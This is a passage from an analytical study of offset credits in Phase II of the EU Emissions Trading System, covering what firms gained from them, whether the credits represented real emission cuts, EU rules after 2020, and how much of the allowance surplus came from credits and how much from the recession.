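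The firm's emissions play no part in the size of the gain. If q is the number of credits it surrenders, P the price of an allowance, p the price of a credit and F the fixed cost of arranging the trade, then

Gain = q × (P − p) − F

where q can be no larger than the credit limit or the firm's emissions. A power station that is 300,000 allowances short makes the same profit from 200,000 credits, because it has to buy 200,000 fewer allowances. A firm that banks the extra allowances instead of selling them does better still if the price rises, and worse if it falls.

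Such buying normally closes a price gap by bidding up the cheaper asset, but the credit limit kept this gap from closing completely. A firm that had used up its credit entitlement could still use allowances for compliance, but not more credits. Stephan and colleagues regard this limit as the only rational explanation for the discount, but think the discount arose mainly because many installations did not know they could surrender credits. The risk that the EU would stop accepting a type of credit must also have lowered its price.

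Among the roughly 8,000 installations that surrendered at least one international credit, Stephan and colleagues found that an installation's surplus or shortage of allowances explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in credit use. It also did not affect how likely an installation was to use credits. The best predictor of credit use was the number of credits an installation was entitled to use.

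### Which firms used credits and what they saved

About seven in ten installations surrendered an international credit at some point in Phase II, and these accounted for 90 per cent of emissions. The share doing so in a given year rose from 15 per cent in 2008 to 54 per cent in 2012. Participation depended more on an installation's size than on its sector. Among installations that emitted over 500,000 tonnes a year, 95 per cent took part, compared with 61 per cent of those that emitted below 50,000 tonnes.

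The fixed cost F explains much of this difference. An installation with 20,000 free allowances a year and the average limit could use 13,600 credits over the phase. At the average price gap of about €3.80, it would gain some €52,000 in five years, out of which it had to pay for learning the rules and finding a seller. Naegele (2018), in *Offset Credits in the EU ETS*, asked why many firms left part of their quota unused, seemingly giving up the profit. In an earlier version, *Offset Credits in the EU Emissions Trading System*, she estimated that transaction costs made the trade unprofitable for many small emitters.

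Small installations that took part used 95 per cent of their entitlement, usually in one or two batches, while the very large ones used 86 per cent. Once a firm has paid the fixed cost of taking part, it has a strong incentive to use its full entitlement.

Something similar happened in California's carbon market, where many firms never bought an offset although offsets sometimes sold for less than two-thirds of the price of a permit. *Transaction Costs of Emissions Offsets*, a working paper on the years 2013 to 2020, estimates that the median fixed cost of using offsets was $37,000 to $56,000, and that the average was several times higher. It mentions concern about public relations as one possible part of this cost.

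For the EU, Stephan and colleagues calculated a minimum saving by multiplying each year's credits by that year's average price gap. Their credit counts are slightly higher than the Commission's, probably because they include Norway and, in 2012, airlines.

| Year | CERs (million) | ERUs (million) | Price gap (€) | Minimum saving (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 83.5 | 0 | 4.05 | 338 |
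| 2009 | 77.4 | 3.2 | 1.54 | 125 |
| 2010 | 117.1 | 20.1 | 2.06 | 282 |
| 2011 | 177.8 | 75.8 | 3.34 | 847 |
| 2012 | 219.5 | 284.1 | 4.87 | 2,452 |
| Total | 675.3 | 383.2 | | 4,043 |

Firms made 60 per cent of the saving from credits in 2012, when they used the most credits and the price gap between credits and allowances was widest. Power and heat plants gained at least €2.6 billion, steelworks €455 million and cement works €430 million. The steel and cement industries made these gains while they had far more free allowances than emissions.

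The same authors also give a much higher estimate of €20.8 billion, based on the economist Raphael Trotignon's model of how expensive allowances would have been without credits. They consider this figure likely to be more accurate, though they concede that nobody has validated the model's cost curves at such high prices. They reason that without credits, installations would have had to cut emissions by another billion tonnes. That is hard to reconcile with the surplus. Even without credits and with unchanged emissions, firms would have finished Phase II with nearly 700 million spare allowances, so they could have met their obligations up to 2012 with no further cuts. Firms would have had fewer allowances to bank, and the price would presumably have been higher, but a saving of almost €20 per credit looks too large. The €4 billion estimate is a safer figure for what firms gained from the swap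 itself.

### How credit use grew and where the credits came from

From 2008 to 2011, yearly use of international credits rose from 82 to 252 million, and the share of emissions they covered grew from about 4 per cent in 2008 and 2009 to 7 per cent in 2010 and 13 per cent in 2011. For 2012, firms surrendered over 500 million credits, including 11 million from airlines. These made up 26 per cent of all units surrendered that year.

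Early data made fears that credits would flood the market seem exaggerated. In *Combining cap-and-trade with offsets*, Trotignon (2012) studied the first two years and suggested that firms had not used more credits because of complicated rules, transaction costs for small installations, and uncertainty about supply and about demand from other buyers. Stephan and colleagues describe his assessment of those years as broadly positive.

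The use of international credits was limited mainly by their supply. The UN board issued between 123 and 132 million CERs a year from 2008 to 2010 and then 320 million in 2011, according to the European Commission's 2012 staff paper. Governments issued hardly any ERUs before 2010 (5 million in 2009), because they could not start until 2008 and Russia was sceptical of the scheme, but they issued 88 million in 2011. European firms surrendered credits about as fast as these became available, so the recession did little to slow the use of credits, although it had removed much of the need for them.

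Installations surrendered 1,047 million credits over the whole phase, which made up 10.8 per cent of everything they surrendered and about 75 per cent of the limit on credits. According to the press release that Mondo Visione reprinted, these were 670 million CERs and 378 million ERUs, which add up to one million more because of rounding.

China supplied 63 per cent of the CERs and India 16 per cent. South Korea and Brazil provided most of the rest. Installations had surrendered 456 million CERs by the end of 2011. Only 14,060 of these came from the world's least developed countries, all from Cambodia and Nepal.

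The supply was even more concentrated by project. Elsworth and colleagues found that ten projects accounted for 60 per cent of the CERs surrendered up to 2011. All ten destroyed HFC-23 or nitrous oxide (N2O), another powerful greenhouse gas. The largest, a plant at Onsan in South Korea owned by the French chemical group Rhodia, earned 48 million of the credits surrendered in Europe, more than one in ten.

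Russia and Ukraine supplied about three-quarters of the ERUs surrendered by the end of 2011, and EU member states supplied most of the rest. Jones cites an estimate that 337 million Russian and Ukrainian ERUs entered the market in 2011 and 2012, which would be over 90 per cent of the ERUs that firms surrendered for those two years.

In 2006 Neuhoff and colleagues assumed that between zero and 1,000 million credits would enter the market over the five years. They calculated the upper figure by taking the projected supply of credits to Europe and subtracting a third, which they assumed governments would buy for their own Kyoto targets. Actual use was about 5 per cent above this maximum.

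They were less accurate about the conditions under which this could happen. They expected that if governments issued too many allowances, the price would fall so low that firms would buy few credits, leaving governments to fund most projects. They called the combination of high credit imports and surplus allowances something of a paradox.

From 2009 firms imported ever more credits into a market that already had a surplus. Allowances kept their value even though there were too many, because firms could bank them for Phase III, and their price held between €12 and €16 from early 2009 to mid-2011. Credits from industrial gases cost so little to produce that their sellers could accept almost any price. As long as an allowance sold for more than a credit, firms gained by using credits, however large the surplus.

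### The rush of 2011 and 2012

In November 2010 the Commission proposed to ban credits from HFC-23 projects and from N2O projects at factories that make adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon, partly out of concern that the credits rewarded factories for producing more of the gas. Carbon Mechanisms' *Industrial gas credits to be banned from the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) reported that the proposal also ruled out carrying such credits into Phase III. Member states backed the ban in January 2011, and it became law that June as the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011). It applied from 1 January 2013, with a four-month phase-out for existing projects, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute. Firms could therefore still surrender these credits for their 2012 emissions until 30 April 2013.

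The banned types made up most of the CER supply. By early 2012 HFC-23 projects had earned 45 per cent of all the CERs issued, and N2O projects, which the ban partly covered, another 22 per cent. Holders had over two years' notice that their credits would become worthless in the largest market for them. The Commission's staff acknowledged that this strengthened the incentive to bring the credits to market before the deadline. Parnell, in *EU carbon credit surplus doubles in 2012*, quotes Marcus Ferdinand of Point Carbon, who said when the 2012 figures came out that traders had to use the credits or sell them before the phase closed because "they'd lose all value otherwise".

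Installations surrendered 109.5 million HFC-23 CERs for 2011, twice as many as for 2010. ERUs from HFC projects rose almost ninefold to 24.5 million. Over the whole phase, Stephan and colleagues estimate that industrial-gas credits made up 34 per cent of the roughly two billion credits issued but 60 per cent of those surrendered in the EU. By these figures, EU firms surrendered about 635 million of some 670 million industrial-gas credits, but only about a third of the other kinds.

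The ban alone does not explain the 2012 record. Elsworth and colleagues counted 408 million industrial-gas credits surrendered by the end of 2011. Subtracting these from the 635 million leaves about 227 million for 2012, or 45 per cent of that year's credits. The two studies may define the category slightly differently, but more than half of the credits firms surrendered for 2012 were probably types the ban did not cover.

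Most of the others were ERUs, which had their own deadline. Because the 2009 Copenhagen summit produced no new climate treaty, stricter default rules took effect for Phase III. Installations could use CERs from projects registered after 2012 only if the projects were in the least developed countries. They could use ERUs that countries outside the EU issued after 2012 only if those countries accepted new Kyoto targets. Russia and Ukraine issued just over 500 million ERUs between March 2012 and March 2013, about four times as many as in the previous three years. Firms surrendered 284 million ERUs for 2012, up from 76 million for 2011.

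The rule on new CER projects also increased supply, because developers hurried to register projects before the end of 2012. Elsworth and colleagues add that firms feared further restrictions, particularly on large hydroelectric dams, and wanted to use their entitlement while they knew their credits still counted. Each new restriction was announced well in advance, which gave holders a reason to use credits sooner.

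Credit prices collapsed at the same time. Until 2012 they had followed the allowance price at a modest discount. By the middle of that year, most firms had bought or contracted for all the credits they could use up to 2020, and the large supply of Russian and Ukrainian ERUs arrived just as they stopped buying. CERs fell below €1 while allowances still cost about €7. The wider gap made the swap more profitable for firms with entitlement left and drew in installations that had not used credits before.

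By May 2013 about 560 million credits remained unsold. Stephan and colleagues concluded that the restrictions on credit types had become obsolete before they took effect, because firms already held as many credits as the rules allowed them to use. They also thought any further limit on credits, which the Commission was still considering in November 2012, would come too late.

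## Whether the credits represented real emission cuts

Each credit that a firm surrendered left one allowance unused, whether or not the project behind it had really cut emissions. The quality of the credits therefore affected the climate but not the size of the surplus. If a project really cut a tonne, the credit moved that cut from Europe to the host country. If the cut would have happened without the credit, a European plant could emit one more tonne with no additional reduction elsewhere.

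### Additionality and the baseline

The CDM's rules required emission cuts to be "real, measurable and additional", in the words of *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, an evaluation of its HFC-23 projects. A cut is additional if it would not have happened without the income from credits.

The Indian paper mill in the earlier invented example earned 40,000 credits against a baseline of 100,000 tonnes. The table gives three possibilities for what it would have emitted if it could not earn credits.

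| Emissions without credits (tonnes) | Real cut | Credits earned | Added to the EU surplus | Extra emissions worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| 85,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 15,000 |
| 60,000 | 0 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Let B be the baseline, M the measured emissions and T what the mill would truly have emitted without credits. The mill earns B − M credits and cuts T − M tonnes, so

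Extra emissions = (B − M) − (T − M) = B − T

Measured emissions cancel out of the calculation, so even perfect monitoring of the mill cannot reveal an error in the baseline. If the baseline is too low, the trade reduces world emissions instead of raising them. In either case, the effect occurs only when someone in Europe uses the freed allowances, which may take years, and it never occurs if the EU cancels them first.

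The developer writes the baseline, which estimates emissions without the project, and earns more when that estimate is high. The European buyer has no reason to object, because a credit covers a tonne of its emissions whether or not the cut was real. The main check is therefore the authority that approves the project.

### Making waste gas in order to destroy it

The HFC-23 projects appear additional in that burning a waste gas earns nothing by itself, so a factory with no legal duty to burn it would normally let it escape. But the credits paid far more than destroying the gas cost, which gave factories a reason to produce more of it. CERs sold for more than €24 at their peak in 2008, according to the Carbon Pulse news report *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. Nineteen HFC-23 projects earned over 540 million credits, about a third of all CERs issued by then.

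Suppose a factory would normally release 100 tonnes of HFC-23 a year. It runs its process less carefully, makes 130 tonnes and burns them all. At 12,000 credits a tonne it earns 1.56 million credits, but it has kept only 1.2 million tonnes of CO2 equivalent out of the air. The other 360,000 credits are for gas it made in order to destroy. At €8 a credit and the low destruction cost DuPont estimated, burning the extra 30 tonnes costs €54,000 and brings in €2.88 million.

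Data from the registered CDM projects fit this account. *Perverse incentives under the CDM* found that the factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits than when they could. A study by the US research institute Resources for the Future, summarised by Carbon Pulse, is more favourable to the programme as a whole. It found that some factories had raised their output of the refrigerant between 2001 and 2004, the years that set their baselines, and so earned too many credits. Other projects earned too few, and the two errors may have cancelled out. Both findings can be true, since a factory can inflate its own credits while the total for all 19 stays roughly right.

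The clearest case comes from JI projects in Russia. Schneider and Kollmuss (2015), in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects*, examined three projects that destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), both very powerful greenhouse gases, and compared how much waste gas the plants produced before and after the rules for earning credits changed. In 2011 all three dropped safeguards from their project documents, and waste gas rose to levels the plants had never reached before, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reported that the plants included KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region and one belonging to HaloPolymer.

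The plants' output of their main products did not rise in step with their waste, so higher production cannot explain the extra waste. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) reports that income from credits could exceed the cost of making the main product, so a plant could have profited from running its process for the waste alone.

The study covers only three projects and has no comparison group of plants without credits. Its strongest evidence is that all three plants changed at the same time, when they could first gain from it. Kollmuss told reporters that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to this pattern, according to The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'*. EU firms' use of ERUs from HFC projects jumped in the same year, so credits for much of the extra gas probably ended up covering European emissions.

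### Credits backed by spare national allowances

A JI host country had to give up one Kyoto allowance for each ERU it issued, which gave a protection against false credits that the CDM lacked. Suppose a country may emit 100 million tonnes, expects to emit exactly that, and approves a million ERUs for a project that cut nothing. It now has allowances for only 99 million tonnes and must cut a million tonnes somewhere else, so world emissions do not rise.

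The protection fails if the country expects to emit only 60 million tonnes, because it then gives up allowances it would never have used. A false ERU lets a European plant emit an extra tonne with no matching cut elsewhere. Russia and Ukraine, which issued by far the most ERUs, were in this position, so their governments could approve weak projects and earn foreign income for their companies without giving up allowances they needed.

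National governments alone oversaw 97 per cent of JI projects, according to Climate Home News' *Russia, Ukraine dodgy carbon offsets cost the climate*. In Ukraine, a common type of project put out or prevented fires in coal waste heaps. Many projects had begun before their developers thought of claiming credits. Vladyslav Zhezherin, a Ukrainian consultant who worked on the research, compared the business to printing money.

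In *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) judged that about three-quarters of Joint Implementation (JI) credits were unlikely to represent additional cuts, and that using JI credits may have raised world emissions by about 600 million tonnes. Countries had issued 872 million of these credits, called ERUs, by March 2015. Of the six largest project types, which the team assessed in more detail, only N2O destruction at nitric acid plants had high environmental integrity overall.

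If three-quarters of the 378 million ERUs that EU installations surrendered also did not represent real cuts, about 280 million tonnes of the reductions that firms claimed never took place, equal to more than a quarter of all the credits they used. This estimate is rough because it assumes that European firms bought the same mix of projects as everyone else. It also relies on experts' judgement of whether each kind of project needed the money from selling credits, which nobody can observe directly.

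### Evidence from wind farms and across project types

Most CERs surrendered in Phase II came from industrial gases, but the best evidence on additionality concerns wind power. In *Do carbon offsets offset carbon?*, Calel, Colmer and colleagues (2025) studied over 1,000 wind farms in India, some of which earned CERs. The 2021 version covered about 1,350 farms, 476 of them registered with the CDM, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova.

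"Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?" ranks wind farms by how profitable they looked before construction, using features such as location, so it does not have to guess what each owner would have done without credits. If investors built on a poor site without credits, they would very likely have built on a better one without credits too. The paper therefore counts any farm that received credits as not needing them if it looked strictly better than a competitor built without them.

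By this test, at least 52 per cent of the approved credits went to wind farms that investors would very likely have built anyway. The true share could be higher, because the test can miss farms that did not need the money. India was also a favourable case for the CDM, since many people had expected it to add a lot of wind power there.

A London School of Economics press release applied the rate for Indian wind to the whole CDM to get 6.1 billion tonnes of extra CO2. That total is several times the number of CERs issued by the time of Carbon Pulse's report, so it presumably includes credits that approved projects might earn later. The calculation also assumes that factories destroying waste gas would have been as likely as wind farm investors to go ahead without credits, which is doubtful. The 52 per cent figure for Indian wind is much better supported.

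*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects that had earned credits with 51 studies of similar activities that had not, according to the Max Planck Society's *Climate Impact of Carbon Crediting Projects Is Substantially Overestimated*. The credited projects had claimed almost a billion tonnes of cuts, about a fifth of all credits issued under any programme. On average, the real cuts were about a sixth of those claimed, according to *Climate impact of carbon credits is substantially overestimated* by Oeko-Institut, a German research institute that took part in the study.

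The study's finding that an average of one-sixth of credits were sound cannot be applied to the billion credits in Phase II, because it covers many programmes and the EU's credits came mainly from a few industrial processes. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for the credits that European firms surrendered. The ERUs were probably the worst. The sound share of the CERs from HFC-23 is uncertain within a wide range, because of the dispute over how the baseline errors add up.

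### The case for the credits

A tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Defenders of offsetting therefore argue that if avoiding a tonne costs €1 in India and €20 in Germany, paying for the cut in India achieves the same result for less. Firms in the EU saved at least €4 billion in Phase II by using credits.

The argument that credits save money depends on whether they represent real cuts, since a firm that buys a false credit saves money only because nobody has made the cut. The argument is strongest for credits from factories that destroyed waste gas they would have produced anyway, but destroying the gas cost far less than the credits sold for. The factory owners, and the traders between them and the European buyers, kept the difference.

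Credits also fund projects that might otherwise find no investor, as Toetzke, one of the researchers on the 2024 study, noted in a statement published by the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2024). He argued that certificates should go only to projects that are hard to finance in other ways, which would raise the price of certificates and give companies more reason to cut their own emissions. In Phase II, little of this funding went to the poorest countries, which supplied almost none of the credits.

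Additionality depends on an estimate of what emissions would have been without the project. This baseline can be too low as well as too high, so credits can also understate the real cuts. But the errors are unlikely to be random, because developers choose which projects to submit and have a strong incentive to choose those with generous baselines.

### Credits in EU law after 2020

Firms could use Kyoto credits in the EU ETS from 2008 to 2020, according to Renewable Matter, an environmental magazine. Since then, they have had to surrender allowances. EU law now allows credits again as a way of meeting the 2040 target of cutting net emissions to 90 per cent below their 1990 level.

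The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/667* (2026) allows credits to contribute up to 5 per cent of 1990 net emissions from 2036, which leaves a cut of 85 per cent to be made within the EU. The EU may also consider a pilot period from 2031 to 2035. The credits must come under Article 6 of the Paris Agreement, which lets countries trade emission cuts. The EU has yet to write detailed rules on additionality, permanence, verification and double counting.

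Renewable Matter estimates that the new limit, 5 per cent of 1990 emissions, equals 230 to 245 million tonnes a year. That is slightly more than the average of 209 million credits a year that firms surrendered in Phase II, although the new limit applies to the whole economy.

The same cut would be counted twice if both the host country and the EU claimed it. The usual remedy is for the host to add each tonne it sells to its own emissions total, much as JI hosts gave up a Kyoto allowance for each credit. This remedy has the same weakness as the JI rule, because a country with a target far above its expected emissions can add those tonnes without cutting anything. An article on VoxDev, a development economics website, warns that Article 6 and the new Chinese and Indian markets allow trading under rules similar to the CDM's.

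The regulation's clause on credits does not mention the ETS. The next clause does, but it concerns permanent removals of CO2 within the EU. The July 2026 plan for the carbon market, the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would bring credits in by an indirect route. Renewable Matter describes how it would work:

- Firms would still surrender only allowances.
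- The Commission would set aside up to 260 million allowances from the cap, auction them, and spend the money on up to 260 million credits between 2036 and 2040.
- To make room, the cap would fall by 1.7 per cent a year in that period instead of 2.7 per cent.
- The Commission would report on the credit market by 31 January 2033, and if it found too few good credits, the cap would go back to falling by 2.7 per cent.

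The quantity averages 52 million a year, a quarter of the Phase II rate. It is roughly 2 per cent of the EU's 1990 emissions according to ICAP (2026), a forum for governments with carbon markets. Unlike in Phase II, lawmakers would fix the extra supply years ahead, so firms could not add to it when demand was weak, and they would no longer keep the profit from the gap between the two prices.

The plan would not remove the risk of false credits. If the 260 million credits represented no real cuts, European plants could still emit up to 260 million tonnes more than they otherwise would have. The European Environmental Bureau, a federation of environmental groups, objected on these grounds in *Commission caves to industrial laggards, weakening EU carbon market* (2026), calling the plan a way to bring in credits "through the backdoor".

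Ireland, which holds the EU's rotating presidency in the second half of 2026, has proposed a pilot from 2031 to 2035 in which firms in the ETS could potentially use credits directly to meet some of their obligations, according to Bloomberg's *Ireland Floats EU Carbon Reform Tweaks to Advance Divisive Talks*. For the years from 2036, the Irish text also lists six ranges for expected credit purchases, each with its own rate of decline for the cap. The cap would fall faster when the EU expects to buy fewer credits. Ireland wants environment ministers to agree a common position on 11 December. They would then have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

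## How much of the surplus each cause explains

All 1,048 million credits that installations surrendered for Phase II count towards the surplus, because each one freed an allowance, whatever its quality. Working out how large the surplus would have been without the credits or without the recession is harder than counting credits, because it requires estimating what emissions, prices and credit sales would have been.

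### The shares by count

The table rearranges figures from CDC Climat Research's October newsletter (2013), which gives a balance for every year of the phase. The first row is allowances issued minus verified emissions, which is what the surplus would have been if firms had emitted the same amount but used no credits.

| Million | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
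| Allowances minus emissions | −117 | 172 | 152 | 205 | 282 | 694 |
| Credits surrendered | 84 | 80 | 137 | 254 | 493 | 1,048 |
| Change in surplus | −33 | 252 | 289 | 459 | 775 | 1,742 |
| Credits' share of the surplus so far | | 75% | 59% | 57% | 60% | |

By this count, credits make up 60 per cent of the final surplus and just over half of the broader total of almost two billion, which includes Phase III allowances sold early. The newsletter lists 407 million auctioned allowances, while the brief by Gloaguen and Alberola lists 400 million. The difference explains almost all of the eight-million discrepancy in the brief's sums.

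Subtracting the international credits leaves a surplus of 694 million allowances, in line with the Commission's 2010 forecast for a market without credits. The credits more than doubled the surplus.

The fall in emissions was larger than the 694 million surplus it left, because that surplus is a net figure. In 2008 firms emitted 117 million tonnes more than the year's allowances covered, so emissions had to fall by about that much before any allowances were left over. The table therefore doesn't show that credits explain 60 per cent of the surplus and the recession 40 per cent.

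### Taking away one cause at a time

Suppose emissions had stayed at their 2008 level of 2,120 million tonnes a year, a total of 10,600 million tonnes over the five years, and governments had still issued 10,403 million allowances. The table shows the balance at the end of 2012 with and without the offset credits.

| Balance at the end of 2012 (million) | No credits | 1,048 million credits |
|---|---|---|
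| Emissions stay at the 2008 level | −197 | 851 |
| Actual emissions | 694 | 1,742 |

With neither lower emissions nor credits, firms would have ended the phase 197 million allowances short, about 2 per cent of what they emitted. Either cause alone would have turned that shortage into a large surplus.

The fall in emissions below the 2008 level added 891 million to the balance and the credits added 1,048 million, or 46% and 54% of the two combined. These shares depend on the baseline year. In 2007, before the downturn, installations emitted 2,165 million tonnes, or about 2,184 million including Norway, which joined in 2008. Measured from that higher figure, lower emissions added 1,211 million and credits still added 1,048 million, so the shares become 54% and 46%. Against a baseline of growing emissions, lower emissions would explain still more of the surplus.

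### What the calculation leaves out

Holding everything else fixed leaves out the growth in supply. Governments issued 2,002 million allowances in 2008 and 2,148 million in 2012. If they had kept to the 2008 pace, they would have issued 393 million fewer over the phase, and the surplus would have been about 1,350 million. Some of the extra allowances went to new plants that needed them, so not all of the 393 million was excess. The number of installations grew by 7 per cent during the phase, according to Gloaguen and Alberola.

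The calculation also assumes that firms would have emitted just as much if the EU had banned credits. A ban would have made allowances dearer, and dearer allowances would have led some firms to emit less. Let E be actual emissions and E′ emissions under a ban. Then

Surplus without credits = 694 million + (E − E′)

If a ban on credits had led firms to cut another 100 million tonnes, the surplus without credits would have been 794 million, and the credits would have caused 948 million of the actual surplus. The count of 1,048 million is therefore the most that credits can have contributed, provided that a higher price does not raise emissions.

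The true figure lies below that, by an amount that depends on how strongly emissions respond to the carbon price. *Assessing the factors behind CO2 emissions changes* (Gloaguen and Alberola, 2013) estimated this response from data on 21 countries. By their figures, doubling the price would have cut emissions by at most about 0.4 per cent, or 40 million tonnes over the phase, and even that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The response was weak partly because coal was cheap. In September 2013, CDC Climat Research calculated that power companies would gain by switching from coal to gas only if allowances cost around €32, when they actually cost about €5. The response could have been stronger in 2009, when gas was cheaper.

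Without the recession, allowances would have cost more, so firms would have saved more money with each credit and wanted to use more of them. But firms were already surrendering credits about as fast as the issuing bodies supplied them, so they probably could not have used many more before 2012. Adding the two effects together, as the table does, is therefore a reasonable approximation.

### Would the cap have restrained firms without a recession?

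The 10.4 billion allowances and the credit limit of about 1.4 billion made 11.8 billion units available for the phase. If emissions had stayed at their level in 2007, the last year before the downturn, they would have totalled 10.8 billion tonnes over the five years, leaving about a billion units to spare.

The two totals cover slightly different systems. The 2007 figure includes Bulgaria and Romania, which joined that year, but leaves out Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Of these three, only Norway matters for the sum, and adding its 19 million tonnes a year reduces the spare units to about 880 million.

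Assuming flat emissions is also too low, because the economy would have grown without the recession. Between 2005 and 2007 the EU's GDP rose by 5.8 per cent and emissions in the system rose by 2.1 per cent on a like-for-like basis. Before the recession, according to Gloaguen and Alberola, the Commission based its plans on GDP growth of 2.2 per cent a year. At the same ratio of emissions growth to GDP growth, emissions would have grown by about 0.8 per cent a year, which is rounded up to 1 per cent in the last row of the next table.

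| Assumed emissions (with Norway) | Five-year total (million tonnes) | Balance, no credits | Balance, credits actually used | Balance, full credit limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 level | 10,600 | −197 | 851 | 1,203 |
| 2007 level | 10,920 | −517 | 531 | 883 |
| 2007 level, growing 1% a year | 11,252 | −849 | 199 | 551 |

In every row, firms would have been short of allowances without credits and would have had a surplus with the credits they actually used. The cap was about 5 per cent below 2007 emissions, but with credits up to the limit, firms could together emit 8 per cent more than in 2007.

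The result is less secure if emissions grow. Growth of 1.6 per cent a year would have absorbed all the credits that firms used, and growth of 2.6 per cent would have absorbed the whole credit limit. Emissions grew much more slowly than this from 2005 to 2007, but under the highest emission projection that Neuhoff and colleagues compared in 2006, they would have absorbed more than the whole limit.

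Without the recession, the surplus would also have appeared later. With growth of 1 per cent, firms would have been 239 million units short by the end of 2010 and would have had to cover the gap with the next year's free allowances. The surplus would have come only with the rush of credits for 2012, so allowances would have been scarce for most of the phase, as the planners intended.

### How much of the fall in emissions was due to the recession

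The estimates so far treat the whole fall in emissions as one cause. To separate the recession's effect from those of renewable energy, fuel prices and the carbon price, researchers have to estimate how emissions respond to each.

Gloaguen and Alberola used yearly data for 2005 to 2011 from 21 countries that account for about 93 per cent of the system's emissions. They related each country's emissions to its manufacturing output, the share of renewables in its electricity, its energy use per unit of GDP, and the prices of fuel and carbon. Each country had its own constant in the equation, so the estimates reflect changes within countries rather than permanent differences between them. A 1 per cent fall in manufacturing output went with a fall of about 0.44 per cent in emissions. A 1 per cent rise in the renewables share (from 20 to 20.2 per cent of electricity, for example) went with a fall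 of 0.12 to 0.17 per cent.

They then used the equation to predict emissions in a "business-as-usual" Europe:

- Manufacturing grows by 1.6 per cent a year with no slump, which puts output in 2011 at 11.6 per cent above its 2004 level. The actual rise was 3.6 per cent.
- The renewables share of electricity rises by only 0.2 percentage points a year, as it had since the early 1990s. By 2011 it is 10 per cent higher than in 2004, whereas it actually grew by half.
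- Energy use per unit of GDP falls a little more slowly than it did.
- An allowance costs €1, and gas stays as expensive compared with coal as it was in 2005.

Avoided emissions are the difference between predicted and business-as-usual emissions. The study estimated the part due to each factor by returning only that factor to its business-as-usual path and leaving the others unchanged. It did this in two versions, one measuring energy use by electricity and the other by all primary energy.

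| Tonnes avoided, 2005–2011 (million) | Electricity version | Primary energy version |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 643 (49%) | 454 (39%) |
| Lower manufacturing output | 296 (22%) | 346 (30%) |
| Less energy per unit of GDP | 136 (10%) | 235 (20%) |
| Gas and coal prices | 262 (20%) | left out |
| Carbon price | −13 (−1%) | 116 (10%) |
| Total | 1,324 | 1,151 |

By one estimate, about 1.2 billion tonnes of emissions were avoided, around 30 per cent because of the downturn and 40 to 50 per cent because of renewables. The downturn's share was largest in 2009, at 39 per cent in one version of the estimate and 49 per cent in the other. By 2011 it had fallen to 22 and 29 per cent, and renewables accounted for about half.

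Their results imply that lower output added 375 to 440 million allowances to the surplus. This estimate adds up the years 2008 to 2011, assumes that 2012 was like 2011, and scales up to the whole system. On these figures, credits added more than twice as much to the surplus as the recession did.

Gloaguen and Alberola's estimate of the recession's effect is probably too low. They attribute a fall of 126 to 147 million tonnes across the whole system to the recession in 2009. Emissions from steelworks, cement works and the other industrial sectors fell by 116 million tonnes that year, according to data collected by Kettner and colleagues. If the recession caused all of that industrial fall, the estimate leaves only 10 to 31 million tonnes for power stations. Yet Declercq and colleagues modelled the power sector alone and found that the recession cut its emissions by about 150 million tonnes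 over 2008 and 2009.

The equation measures renewables by their share of electricity, which probably explains part of the gap. Suppose renewables supply 20 of every 100 units of electricity. If a recession cuts demand to 95 units, they still supply 20, because grid operators turn down coal and gas plants first. The renewables share rises from 20 to 21 per cent with no new capacity, and the equation attributes to renewables a saving that the recession caused. A wet year that fills hydroelectric dams has a similar effect. The authors could not separate hydropower from wind and solar, and they acknowledge that their energy-use measures probably capture some of the crisis's effect too.

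Their finding on the carbon price is also weak evidence. The price was the same in every country, so the data contain only seven yearly values of it. They described the paper as preliminary, and their newsletter gives a different cause for about 200 million tonnes of fuel switching. The newsletter attributes it to the carbon price, while the paper attributes it to coal and gas prices and finds no clear effect of the carbon price.

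Bel and Joseph (2014), in *Industrial Emissions Abatement*, concluded nearly the opposite, that the economic crisis caused most of the reduction in emissions. They studied 25 countries from 2005 to 2012 to separate the effect of the crisis from that of the EU ETS. They counted a country as in crisis in any year when its GDP shrank. To estimate the carbon market's effect, they set emissions inside and outside the system to 100 in 2005 and took the gap between the two in each later year. If both groups face the same shocks, a faster fall inside the system should be due to the carbon market.

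When they added this gap to an equation that already included the crisis, the estimated effect of the crisis shrank by 21 per cent, and they took that share as the carbon market's contribution. A second calculation, from the size of the gap itself, gave 23 per cent. They reduced this to just under 21 per cent because the crisis hit harder inside the system than outside it, though the correction factor they print would give about 19 per cent. They attributed about 61 million tonnes of the 294 million tonne fall to the carbon market.

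Their 294 million tonnes is the difference between annual emissions in 2005 and in 2012. Gloaguen and Alberola's 1.2 billion tonnes is a total over seven years, measured against a scenario in which emissions would have grown, so the percentages describe different quantities.

A larger problem is that Bel and Joseph's equation omits renewable energy. Subsidised wind farms lower emissions from power stations, which the carbon market covers, but not from cars or farms, which are outside it. Their measure therefore counts those savings as an effect of the carbon market. It probably does the same with part of the recession's effect, since emissions inside the market fell almost three times as fast in 2009 as those outside. They attribute the remaining reductions to the crisis. Their study is better evidence that the carbon market did little to cut emissions than that the recession caused the rest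 of the fall.

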